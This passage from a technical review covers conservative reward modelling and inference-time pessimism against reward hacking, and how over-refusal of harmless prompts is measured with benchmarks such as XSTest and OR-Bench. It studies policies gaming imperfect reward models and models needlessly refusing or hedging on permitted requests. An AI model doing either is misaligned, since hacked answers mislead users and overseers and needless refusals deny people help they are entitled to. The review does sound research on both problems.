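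The variance-aware policy of Banerjee and colleagues is mild in a different way. It leaves the probability of a very uncertain answer roughly unchanged, whereas an ordinary variance penalty would lower it. It is therefore less likely to discard a good but disputed answer that the starting model already gives, but it also can't make such answers much more common.

### No common setting and few fair comparisons

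No level of caution was consistently best in these experiments. Yan and colleagues found almost the same results for any λ from 0 to 0.6, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found no effect of the penalty weight, and Sun and colleagues found a sharp failure between weights of 10 and 50. These values also can't be compared across methods, because they apply to different quantities, such as an overlap between 0 and 1 or a variance whose size depends on the scale of the scores.

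The comparisons between methods are often unfair to the older ones. Zhang, Ton and colleagues chose AdvPO's margin from four values but report no search over the weight of the ensemble penalties. Sun and colleagues report three weights for PURM, but for the ensemble's variance penalty they used a weight of 0.5 from earlier experiments with different reward models.

The choice of checkpoint also favoured AdvPO. For plain PPO, Zhang, Ton and colleagues evaluated the checkpoint with the highest learned reward on held-out prompts, which may well be badly hacked when there is overoptimization. For AdvPO, they chose a checkpoint with a high learned reward whose uncertainty had not kept rising. The same kind of stopping rule might have helped PPO too. They also noticed that subtracting a penalty can act like a lower learning rate, and rescaled AdvPO's rewards to correct for this. A penalized baseline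 without that correction might simply learn more slowly.

Two methods did much worse when other teams tested them than in their own papers. Yan and colleagues' mixture beat ordinary training in their own experiments but finished 8.4 points below a single reward model in Sun and colleagues' test. Adapter ensembles with a penalty clearly outperformed ordinary RLHF in the paper that proposed the diverse version. But in Zhang, Ton and colleagues' comparison, these ensembles lost to AdvPO by wider margins than plain PPO did, even though the team tried two versions and reported the better one. Differences in models and data may explain part of this, and so may the effort each team put into tuning its own method.

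A fair test would give every method reward models of the same size, the same number of settings to try and the same stopping rule. It would also include the mean rule and a tuned KL penalty. None of these experiments meets all of those conditions, so the milder rules have not been shown to be better than a well-tuned variance penalty.

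## Choosing among sampled answers with an uncertainty penalty

Many of these problems disappear if researchers leave the language model unchanged and use the scoring rule only to choose among its sampled answers. They then don't have to choose checkpoints or learning rates, and they can apply every rule to the same pool of answers. If the questions have known answers, the test doesn't need a gold model either. Two recent methods also use only one reward model, so any improvement comes from caution rather than from averaging several scores.

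### Why more candidates can give a worse answer

Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a question are correct and score 0.9. One answer in 1,000 is a hack, which is wrong but scores 1, and the rest are wrong and score 0. Best-of-n succeeds if the sample contains a correct answer and no hack. That happens 30% of the time with one candidate, 96% with ten, 90% with a hundred and 37% with a thousand.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this rise and fall in general. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error over the language model's ordinary answers. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as before, so the mean squared error over the selected answers is at most nε², and the average error is at most ε√n. This part of the loss grows with n. The other part shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good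 answer. How fast it shrinks depends on how well the language model covers good answers. The coverage coefficient C measures this by taking the ratio of an ideal policy's probability for an answer to the language model's, averaged over the ideal policy's answers. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss is at most, apart from constants and logarithms,

C/n + ε√n

The bound is lowest when n is about (C/ε)^(2/3) and rises beyond that point. Huang and colleagues also prove that on some problems the loss grows in proportion to ε√n. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) extends this result to systems that return k answers and count only the best one. The provable loss is smaller by a factor of √k, but it still doesn't vanish as n grows.

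Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n can leave a loss of order ε^(2/3), while the lower limit for any method is of order ε√C. With ε at 0.01 and C near 1, these are about 0.046 and 0.01. When answers are simply right or wrong, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal. If a share p of the answers is correct, an ideal policy that chooses evenly among them multiplies each one's probability by 1/p, so no answer's probability rises by an unusually large factor. But the right n depends on how common hacks are, which developers usually don't know and which can differ from prompt to prompt.

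### How InferenceTimePessimism works

Huang and colleagues' method, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how far selection can shift the probabilities, so that n can grow safely. It penalizes the chi-squared divergence from the language model, which equals half of C(π) − 1, where C(π) is the coverage coefficient of the new policy π. The reward model's average error on that policy's answers is at most ε√C(π), so the penalty discourages policies whose scores could be far too high. With π₀ as the language model and r̂ as the reward model, the best policy under this penalty gives each answer the probability

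π₀(y) × max(0, (r̂(y) − t)/β)

where β sets the degree of caution and t is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The method approximates this policy by rejection sampling:

1. Draw n answers from the language model and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which the average of max(0, (score − t)/β) over the n answers is 1.
3. Go through the answers in turn. Accept each one with probability (score − t)/(highest possible score − t), or zero if its score is below t.
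4. Return the first accepted answer. If there is none, return a random answer. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues returned the highest-scoring answer instead.

An answer's probability rises linearly with its score under this policy, but exponentially under a KL penalty. The table shows how often each penalty would lead to a correct answer in the example above, given unlimited samples.

| β | Chi-squared penalty | KL penalty |
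|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.9% | 51.3% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| 0.01 | 98.7% | 1.3% |

With β at 1, both penalties are so heavy that the policy still gives a wrong answer about half the time. With β at 0.01, the hack dominates the policy's answers under the KL penalty but not under the chi-squared penalty.

For any β and a large enough n, the loss is at most of order

ε√C + βC + ε²/β

Setting β to ε/√C makes this bound ε√C, the best any method can guarantee. Developers know neither ε nor C, so they have to tune β, but the guarantee still holds when they draw more samples.

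The protection comes from a cap on how much the chi-squared policy can raise an answer's probability. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than 1 + 1/β times as likely as before. The same cap can make the policy miss a rare solution. Suppose only one answer in 1,000 is correct, and the reward model rightly scores it 1 and all the others 0. The best of 5,000 samples is correct 99% of the time, while the chi-squared policy with β at 0.1 is correct about 1% of the time.

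### Gains with weak reward models, losses with strong ones

Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MATH (competition problems) and college-level multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They generated about 20,000 answers per question and compared InferenceTimePessimism with the best of 8,192 samples. The table lists the reward models in order of size and gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single random answer, with Mistral-7B as the language model.

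| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 4.2 | −12.1 | 10.3 | −20.1 |
| Gemma-RM | 25.4 | 22.5 | 46.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama-RM | 57.3 | 58.3 | 129.6 | 133.1 |
| ArmoRM | 53.2 | 63.7 | 91.4 | 102.1 |

With OASST, best-of-n did worse than picking an answer at random, but adding pessimism made it do better than random. With ArmoRM, pessimism lowered the GSM8K score by 10.5 points, well outside the margin of error. Across all four language models in the paper's tables, pessimism had the higher average in 20 of 22 comparisons with the two smaller reward models, with one tie. With the two larger ones, it had the lower average in 14 of 22, though many of the differences are within the margin of error.

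The comparison is tilted towards pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but did not tune n for best-of-n. They report that the two methods perform similarly once n is tuned. Pessimism becomes best-of-n as β approaches zero, so its loss with ArmoRM suggests that no β they tried was small enough. They examined one GSM8K question on which ArmoRM gave its highest scores only to correct answers. Best-of-n can't be hacked in such a case, and they acknowledge that pessimism may be too conservative when a reward model already scores answers too low.

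Since every answer in these tests is right or wrong, the theory predicts little advantage over a well-tuned best-of-n. It predicts a larger advantage for open-ended answers, but a trial on 128 AlpacaEval prompts was too noisy to distinguish the methods.

### A penalty on atypical answers

The chi-squared method has no estimate of how uncertain the score of a particular answer is. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, supply one. Block also helped design InferenceTimePessimism, which this later paper criticizes as too conservative in practice. The new method, caution, picks the answer with the highest value of

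reward score − λ × prediction error

The prediction error comes from a second network, which learns to predict the reward model's tenth-layer activations for each answer. It is trained on the language model's own answers to GSM8K training questions, without correctness labels. The network predicts well on answers like these and badly on unfamiliar ones, so a large error indicates an atypical answer. Reinforcement learning researchers had used the same error as a bonus for exploring new situations, whereas this method uses it as a penalty.

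When the second network copied the reward model's architecture, it predicted the reward model's features more accurately, but selection became less accurate, probably because the network also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers well. Training the second network to predict a random network's outputs instead never raised the best selection accuracy above that of the reward model alone.

Yu and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B to write the answers and OASST to score them. BigBench-Hard is a set of varied reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

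| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Caution greatly reduced the decline in accuracy on GSM8K but did not remove it, although the paper describes accuracy as rising steadily with n. On the other two datasets, the best policy was to ignore the reward model and return the most typical answer. This result strongly supports the penalty, but it also shows how poor the reward model was outside GSM8K, so it gives little evidence of how much caution would hurt performance with a good one.

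Some of the gain may come from formatting. The prompts asked for the final answer in a fixed format, and Yu and colleagues found that the penalty favours answers that follow it. In one example, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers was long, wrong and badly formatted, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. An accuracy of 1.7% on BigBench-Hard is below what guessing would achieve on its many multiple-choice tasks, so the reward model was probably selecting answers that failed on format as well as reasoning. If so, a simple format check would recover part of the gain, but the paper doesn't report one as a baseline.

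### The weight of the penalty and the number of candidates

Yu and colleagues also varied the penalty's share of the combined score on GSM8K, from 0 (reward model alone) to 1 (penalty alone).

| Penalty's share | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 79.8% |

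Too little caution did much more harm than too much. At a share of 0.8, the penalty counts four times as much as the reward score, and dropping the reward score lost only about one point. A stronger reward model would presumably lower the best share, as the results with ArmoRM suggest.

When n is small, caution helps little because few samples contain a hack. In the example with one hack per 1,000 answers, a sample of ten contains a hack about 1% of the time, so even a perfect detector would gain only about one point. Wrongly rejecting good answers would soon outweigh that gain. Yu and colleagues found the penalty alone slightly too conservative at small n, which they attribute to easy questions where most answers are correct but some are badly formatted. InferenceTimePessimism loses less at small n, at least in the version with the fallback, which returns the highest-scoring answer when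 the method accepts none. This happens often when n and β are both small.

### Correct but unusual answers

Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a method rejects a correct answer for being unusual. These rejections matter most when few of the sampled answers are correct, as on the hard question above. Neither paper reports separate results for such questions, which would measure the effect directly.

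The theory behind caution doesn't address this drawback either. Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-n by a margin that grows with the square root of log n. Their proof represents an answer as a point in space and assumes that the true reward depends only on certain familiar directions, in which the reward model is exactly right. Under these assumptions, an unfamiliar feature can distort the reward model's score but can never make an answer better. In open-ended writing, an unfamiliar feature may be what makes an answer good.

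*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a simpler rule with a similar drawback. The rule picks at random from the highest-scoring 1/M of the answers. With M at 20 and 1,000 samples, it chooses among the top 50. In the first example, those would include about one hack, so the rule would be right about 98% of the time. On the hard question, they would include about one correct answer, so the rule would pick it about 2% of the time.

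Sriraman and Block prove that this rule doesn't get worse as n grows. They judge it by win rate, the chance that its answer beats a random one from the same model. They prove that best-of-n with a tuned n is also optimal by this measure, up to a logarithmic factor. But win rate leaves out much of the helpfulness lost to overcaution. If the scores are right, a random pick from the top 5% wins 97.5% of the time, so even a perfect answer could add only 2.5 points, however much more useful it was. Sriraman and Block report no experiments and concede that the rule may be too conservative in practice.

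### Adjusting caution to the prompt

Since the right amount of caution varies, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, set it separately for each prompt. Their method looks at how the highest scores are spread. It assumes that the share of answers scoring within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ), where scores run from 0 to 1. With κ at 0.5, 1% of answers score above 0.9, and with κ at 2, 32% do. The method estimates κ from the top √n scores and computes

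α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

where κ₀ is a typical value of κ. An α near 1 weights answers exponentially by score, much as a KL penalty does, and an α near 2 weights them linearly. The method is therefore bold when high scores are rare and cautious when they are common.

In tests on GSM8K, MMLU, MATH and AlpacaFarm with up to 1,024 samples, best-of-n often got worse at large n, while InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails peaked higher than InferenceTimePessimism and mostly avoided the decline, but with some combinations of models it only matched one of the other two methods.

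The test may overstate how conservative InferenceTimePessimism is, because Hsu and colleagues weight answers in proportion to their scores, without Huang and colleagues' threshold. Suppose 30% of answers are correct and score 0.9, and the rest are wrong and score 0.5. Weighting in proportion to score selects a correct answer 44% of the time. With β at 0.1, the original method has a threshold of 0.57, which excludes the wrong answers, so it always selects a correct one.

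The spread of scores also doesn't show whether a lone high-scoring answer is a hack or a rare solution. Best-of-Tails treats it as an opportunity either way. Hsu and colleagues add that their estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 samples, so the method has little basis for adjusting its caution at small n.

Another approach is to tune the strength of selection. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces HedgeTune, which looks for the setting that maximizes the true reward. It reports significant gains over standard best-of-n, though Yu and colleagues describe the improvement as limited. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) instead chooses n from logged data, using confidence bounds to guard against making results worse. This applies pessimism to the choice of n without changing the scores of individual answers.

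*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that control robots from images and instructions, choosing among 75 candidate actions at a time. The robot drew a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be drawn, instead of always taking the top-scoring one. Across 60 cases with ten repetitions each, this reduced reward hacking only modestly. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error.

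## How the cost in helpfulness is measured

Most experiments so far have used gold reward, win rate or accuracy to evaluate caution. None of these measures is designed to detect over-refusal or blandness. They can even be misleading about answer quality if researchers compare policies at the wrong points in training or use a biased judge.

### Quality curves and frontiers

Researchers usually measure lost answer quality by plotting gold reward or win rate against KL divergence from the starting model. A conservative rule often changes how far the policy moves, so two policies trained with the same KL coefficient may end up at very different points on the plot.

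Suppose a conservative rule has no effect on quality at any given KL, and the gain in gold reward follows Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning, with α = 1 and β = 0.4. The gain is 1.45 at a KL of 4, 1.79 at a KL of 20 (the peak) and 0.79 at a KL of 100. If the cautious policy ends at a KL of 4 and the ordinary one at 20, caution seems to lower the gain by 0.34. If the ordinary policy ends at 100 instead, caution seems to raise the gain by 0.66. Both differences come only from how far each policy moved, and stopping the ordinary policy at a KL of 4 would have had the same effect.

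Comparing the policies at equal KL removes this problem, but the result may still depend on which KL the researchers choose. A frontier plots the best quality a method reaches at each KL under any of its settings. If the cautious method's frontier is lower at small KL and higher at large KL, caution reduces quality in short training runs and improves it in long ones. The peaks of the two frontiers show which method is better for a developer who can tell when to stop training. For a fair comparison, both methods also need the same amount of preference data, since Aouad and colleagues found that more of it raises the highest gold reward.

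Two results show why methods need to be compared across the whole frontier, since a comparison at a single KL could have missed them. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not measurably change the frontier of gold reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a correction for answer length changed the frontier of win rate against KL but did not eliminate overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

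Rare refusals barely change even a full frontier. If a refusal scores five points below a good answer, one more refusal per thousand requests lowers the average score by only 0.005 points.

### Win rates from model judges

When a language model judges which answer wins, its biases affect the win rate. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on pairs in which one answer was padded with filler. Three favored the padded answer, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. A Claude model slightly favored the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When one answer had instead been cut short, all five usually chose the complete one.

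A judge biased toward long answers can therefore count padding as an improvement and hide reward hacking. It can also overstate how much helpfulness a conservative method loses. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, the minimum rule led to shorter answers than ordinary PPO did, and such a judge would score those answers lower even if they left out nothing useful. A judge biased toward short answers would make the opposite error. Bias toward a format causes similar problems. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, some policies learned to write half their answers as lists, and a judge biased toward lists would rate those policies favorably.

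Researchers can limit the comparison to pairs of answers with similar length and format, but this may hide part of the cost in helpfulness. If a cautious policy leaves out useful detail, its answers become shorter, and matching by length discards those pairs. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the unadjusted win rate alongside length and format.

Win rates can hide blandness too, because the judge sees only one answer from each policy at a time.

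The effect of refusals on a quality score depends on how evaluators count them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests of Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic that passes some of the requests it refuses to an older model. This happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in one evaluator's index, and the evaluator scored the older model's answers. Another evaluator published two sets of scores, one of which counted every refusal as a failure. If the older model answered 60% of the first evaluator's refused tasks correctly, counting them all as failures would lower the score by 4.8 points.

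### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

Measuring over-refusal directly requires special prompts, because models seldom refuse ordinary ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions worded like unsafe ones. They cover ten types, with 25 questions each, including words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), violent verbs with harmless objects, violence in video games, and private details of fictional characters. The test also has 200 unsafe questions made by slightly editing the safe ones, for example by changing a question about killing a Python process to one about killing a person. Without these, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

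Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automated the process to produce 80,000 prompts:

1. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests in ten categories, such as violence and privacy.
2. The same model rewrote each one as five prompts meant to be harmless but likely to trigger a refusal.
3. Three other models voted on whether each prompt was safe. A prompt they rejected could still qualify if they judged an actual answer to it safe.

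OR-Bench also has a hard subset of a little over 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models of the time refused. Some of those refusals may have been correct, because some toxic prompts may have survived the vote and models are especially likely to refuse them. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the prompts were toxic before the vote, 1.8% would be toxic afterwards. That is about 1,450 of the 80,000, more than the whole hard subset. They say the true share before the vote was below 10%, but even a few hundred toxic prompts could distort the hard subset.

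### Grading refusals and partial refusals

The cheapest way to identify refusals is to search responses for phrases such as "I can't help with that". Cui and colleagues found that this agreed closely with GPT-4's grading on two models, but it works less well on newer ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) compared phrase matching with two model judges on 7,664 prompts, some of them harmful. Phrase matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while the judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, phrase matching gave 7.0% and the judges gave 11.5%, because its refusals begin conversationally.

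A classifier that detects harmful content misses over-refusal. As *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out, a refusal of a harmless request is safe content, so the classifier correctly labels it safe. Judges that look for refusals are more dependable. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found a correlation of 0.99 between two judges' estimates of over-refusal across 21 open-weight models, compared with 0.36 for their estimates of harmful answers.

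Partial refusals are harder to classify. For XSTest, Röttger and colleagues graded answers by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, such as a lecture followed by the requested answer. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%. XSTest counts an answer that only suggests an alternative as a full refusal, while the five-level scale in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) treats a refusal with a useful alternative as soft, one step from a direct answer. Researchers using the two scales could reach different conclusions about a policy that learned to redirect people.

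*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) graded answers to requests for help with protein design. Each request came in three versions that differed only in how dangerous the protein or its source was. Even for the harmless versions, counting hedged and incomplete answers as refusals raised the refusal rate by 18 percentage points. Anthropic tracks a related fault, "wet blanket" responses, which are too cautious but aren't refusals.

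None of these scales measures whether a compliant answer is good. XSTest counts any direct attempt to answer as compliance, even an inaccurate one, so a policy could pass with vague answers.

### How much the tests can still detect

Jordan's tests from August 2026 show that XSTest can do little to distinguish recent models. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each model refused.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard subset | FalseReject |
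|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

On XSTest, a single refusal changes the over-refusal rate by 0.4 percentage points, so the test can reveal a large increase in over-refusal but not a small one. *FalseReject* (2025) introduced a newer set of prompts because older sets had become too easy, and the new set still separates the models well. Refusal rates are also close to zero on Anthropic's own test, which covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model refused none of the harmless prompts when used without a system prompt and 0.34% on the claude.ai website.

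Those figures leave out separate safety classifiers, which can block a request regardless of what the model would have written. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, Jordan found that such a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, nearly three times as many as the model refused. A conservative training objective affects only the model's refusals, so an experiment on how much it reduces helpfulness has to count refusals and classifier blocks separately.

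One over-refusal test can't substitute for another, because models can rank differently on each. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, Llama 3 8B refused harmless prompts more than twice as often as Teuken 7B on OR-Bench, but less than half as often on XSTest. *SSP-Bench* (2026) generates new prompts for its own over-refusal test, and found a rank correlation of −0.16 between models' results on that test and on XSTest.

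### Measures of variety

The simplest measure of variety takes several answers to the same prompt and divides the number of distinct pairs of adjacent words by the total number of pairs. "The old clock stopped at midnight" and "An ancient timepiece halted at twelve" have no word pair in common, so they get the maximum score of 1 although they describe the same event. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" score 0.63, although they describe different events. The score also tends to fall as answers get longer, because common word pairs recur, so a policy that writes shorter answers can seem more varied.

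Semantic spread compares meanings instead. A separate model gives each answer an embedding, and answers with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. For n answers with embeddings e₁ to e_n, the spread is

average of 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of answers

The spread of the embeddings is zero if they all point the same way. It can reveal that responses are paraphrases of one another, which a measure of distinct wording would miss, but it may not capture differences in style or plot between stories on the same subject. Irrelevant and wrong answers also increase the spread, so a higher value is an improvement only if quality does not fall.

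For creative work, people can rate originality and quality without knowing which policy wrote each piece. They can recognize an unoriginal idea even when the wording is new, but their ratings are expensive and they often disagree. A rater who sees only one story per policy can't notice that the policy always writes that story, so some ratings should cover sets of answers from the same policy.

All three measures depend on the sampling settings, since a lower temperature makes any model's responses less varied. Ordinary RLHF may also reduce variety. To isolate the loss caused by conservatism, researchers need to compare a conservative policy not only with the starting model but also with an ordinary RLHF policy that has the same temperature and a similar KL divergence from the starting model.

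### Combining refusal rates into one number

Some studies combine a model's correct and incorrect refusals into a single score. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, use the F1 score to compare ways of training models to refuse harmful requests. F1 combines precision, the share of refusals that were correct, with recall, the share of harmful prompts refused. If a model refuses a share h of harmful prompts and a share b of harmless ones, and there are m harmless prompts for each harmful one, then

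F1 = 2h / (1 + h + bm)

The score therefore depends on the mix of prompts. Chen and colleagues used 500 harmless and 313 harmful prompts, so m was 1.6. With their method, PreSafe, their 14-billion-parameter model refused 95.2% of harmful prompts and 8.8% of harmless ones. With an earlier method, SafeChain, it refused 47.1% and 1.0%. The table applies the formula to these rates for other mixes.

| Harmless prompts per harmful one | PreSafe | SafeChain |
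|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 91.0% | 63.4% |
| 15 | 58.2% | 58.1% |
| 100 | 17.7% | 38.1% |

The ranking reverses even though neither model's behaviour changes from row to row. F1 also doesn't count the harmless prompts a model answers. A model that refused all 813 prompts in the study would score 55.6%, more than SafeChain scored with two of the six base models.

Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. J doesn't depend on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, but it includes an unstated judgement about how bad each kind of error is. If real traffic has 100 harmless requests for every harmful one, using J means counting one harmful answer as being as bad as 100 needless refusals. Weidener and colleagues also count refusals of their most dangerous category as correct, although those prompts describe legitimate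 research.

Al Hasan and Biswas argue for reporting both the over-refusal rate and the rate of harmful answers. Across their 21 models, the two had a correlation of about zero, so neither could be inferred from the other.

### How traffic changes the verdict

Refusal tests deliberately overrepresent borderline prompts, so their results need weighting by how often such prompts occur in actual use. OpenAI has done something similar for harmful content, using the observed distribution of conversations with one model to estimate how often its successor would break the company's rules. The same method could estimate needless refusals, but someone would have to decide which refused requests were harmless.

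Suppose a cautious objective cuts hacked answers from 20% of all answers to 5%, but raises refusals of borderline harmless prompts from 2% to 6%. Over-refusal triples on a refusal test made up of such prompts. But if 3% of all requests are borderline, the cautious objective adds only 0.03 × 0.04 = 0.0012 refusals per request, or 1.2 per 1,000 requests, and prevents 150 hacked answers per 1,000. The table shows how these results change with the share of borderline requests. The last column shows how many times worse a needless refusal must be than a hacked answer for the ordinary objective to be better.

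| Borderline share | Extra refusals per 1,000 | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.2 | 125 |
| 30% | 12 | 12.5 |
| 100% | 40 | 3.75 |

The general-purpose assistant in the first row should almost certainly use the cautious objective. A service for nurses or security researchers might be closer to the second row, where the better choice depends on the kind of hack. If a hacked answer is only padded, a needless refusal might be 20 times as bad, so the extra refusals would count as 240 hacked answers, more than the 150 avoided. If a hacked answer is a convincing falsehood, it may be worse than a refusal, in which case caution is better in every row.

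The benefit also depends on how common hacking is under the ordinary objective. If 2% of answers were hacked under that objective and 0.5% under the cautious one, all the break-even weights would be a tenth as large, and a weight of 20 would be enough to change the conclusion even for the general-purpose assistant.

This calculation assumes that caution leaves the other answers unchanged. Of every 1,000 answers, 800 were not hacked under the ordinary objective. If caution made each of these worse by a fifth of the harm of a hacked answer, the total harm would equal that of 160 hacked answers and outweigh the benefit. For the general-purpose assistant, a modest loss of quality or variety in ordinary answers could therefore do far more harm than the extra refusals, even though refusals are easier to count.

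## Over-refusal in training experiments and released models

No published study appears to report how often a policy refuses harmless requests after training with the minimum rule or an uncertainty penalty. Coste and colleagues warned that the minimum rule can reduce performance, but they did not count refusals. The idea that conservative ensembles cause over-refusal is therefore a prediction. The nearest evidence comes from training that combines separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

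### How disagreement could affect refusals

Conservative scoring rules could favor refusals because reward models may agree more closely about refusals, which are much alike, than about full answers. Many of the preferred answers in safety data are refusals, which is another reason to expect agreement. Suppose the scores for a refusal have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while those for a full answer have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The mean rule picks the answer. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected minimum of five is 0.18 for the refusal and 0.10 for the answer, so the minimum rule tends to pick the refusal. A variance penalty also favors the refusal once its weight exceeds about 1.4.

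A refusal also only has to score better than a flawed answer. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) gives an example from training a tool-using agent, in which a model judge made pairwise comparisons of four attempts at a harmless request. An answer based on the available files earned 2.5 points, a refusal 2.0, and two answers not based on the files 1.0 and 0.5. The refusal came second even though the judge was told to prefer helpful answers in borderline cases.

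The prediction may fail because safety data mostly contain refusals of harmful requests, so reward models may extrapolate differently to refusals of harmless ones. Some may have learned that refusals are safe, and others that they are useless. Suppose five models score a refusal of a harmless request at 1.5, 1.4, 1.3, −0.4 and −0.5, and all score a plain answer at 0.6. The mean rule picks the refusal, at 0.66, but the minimum rule picks the answer. In this case over-refusal is a form of reward hacking, and the minimum rule prevents it.

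Both arguments depend on the reward models sharing a zero point. Eisenstein and colleagues' regularizer encourages each model to score the two responses in a training pair equally far above and below zero. If every model scores a refusal and an answer this way, a variance penalty favours neither, and any effect on refusals would have to come from how the models score new answers.

The reward models may also agree and be wrong. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces over-refusal to pretraining, in which a model learns very similar representations of harmful prompts and harmless prompts that look harmful. Training it to refuse the harmful prompts then teaches it to refuse the harmless ones too. If reward models have the same problem, the members of an ensemble that share a pretraining run could all overrate refusals, and no rule for combining their scores would correct that. Eisenstein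 and colleagues found the same kind of failure with length and factual detail.

Very strong pessimism has a more predictable effect. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyses a policy that maximizes its advantage over a reference policy, as measured by the least favourable reward model in a set. If the set is too varied, almost any change scores worse under at least one model, so the policy stays nearly identical to the reference. It would then keep the reference policy's refusal behaviour. This would mean fewer needless refusals than ordinary RLHF if RLHF would have added them, and more if RLHF would have removed them.

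Researchers could test much of this without training a policy. RewardBench, a public test of reward models, includes harmless questions, each paired with an answer and a refusal, and *RewardAnything* (2025) credits it with revealing over-refusal tendencies. Scoring those pairs with every member of an ensemble would show whether the members' scores vary more for the answers or the refusals, and how often each scoring rule ranks the refusal above the answer.

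### One quality or two goals

The reward models in an ensemble all estimate the same quality, so if their scores differ, at least one of them is wrong. Taking the minimum score is a precaution against that error. A helpfulness model and a harmlessness model measure different qualities, so their scores can differ even if both are exactly right, and more data will not bring them together. Taking the minimum of these two scores is a decision about how to prioritize helpfulness and harmlessness.

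Suppose a nurse asks for the maximum safe dose of a common painkiller, and the harmlessness model reacts badly to dosage information.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 3.0 | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.5 |
| General advice | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.0 |

The full answer scores highest under the average. Under the minimum it ranks last, below the refusal, because the harmlessness model scores it lower than the helpfulness model scores the refusal. General advice scores highest under the minimum, but it doesn't tell the nurse the dose.

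This ranking depends on how the two scales are aligned. Adding one point to every harmlessness score puts the full answer ahead of the refusal under the minimum, 0.5 to 0. The minimum also doesn't always favor refusals more than the average does. If both scores run from 0 to 1 and a refusal counts as perfectly harmless, the average ranks the refusal higher in every case where the minimum does. They differ in the table because the helpfulness score has no upper limit, so a very high one can outweigh a poor harmlessness score in the average.

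### Combining the goals before 2025

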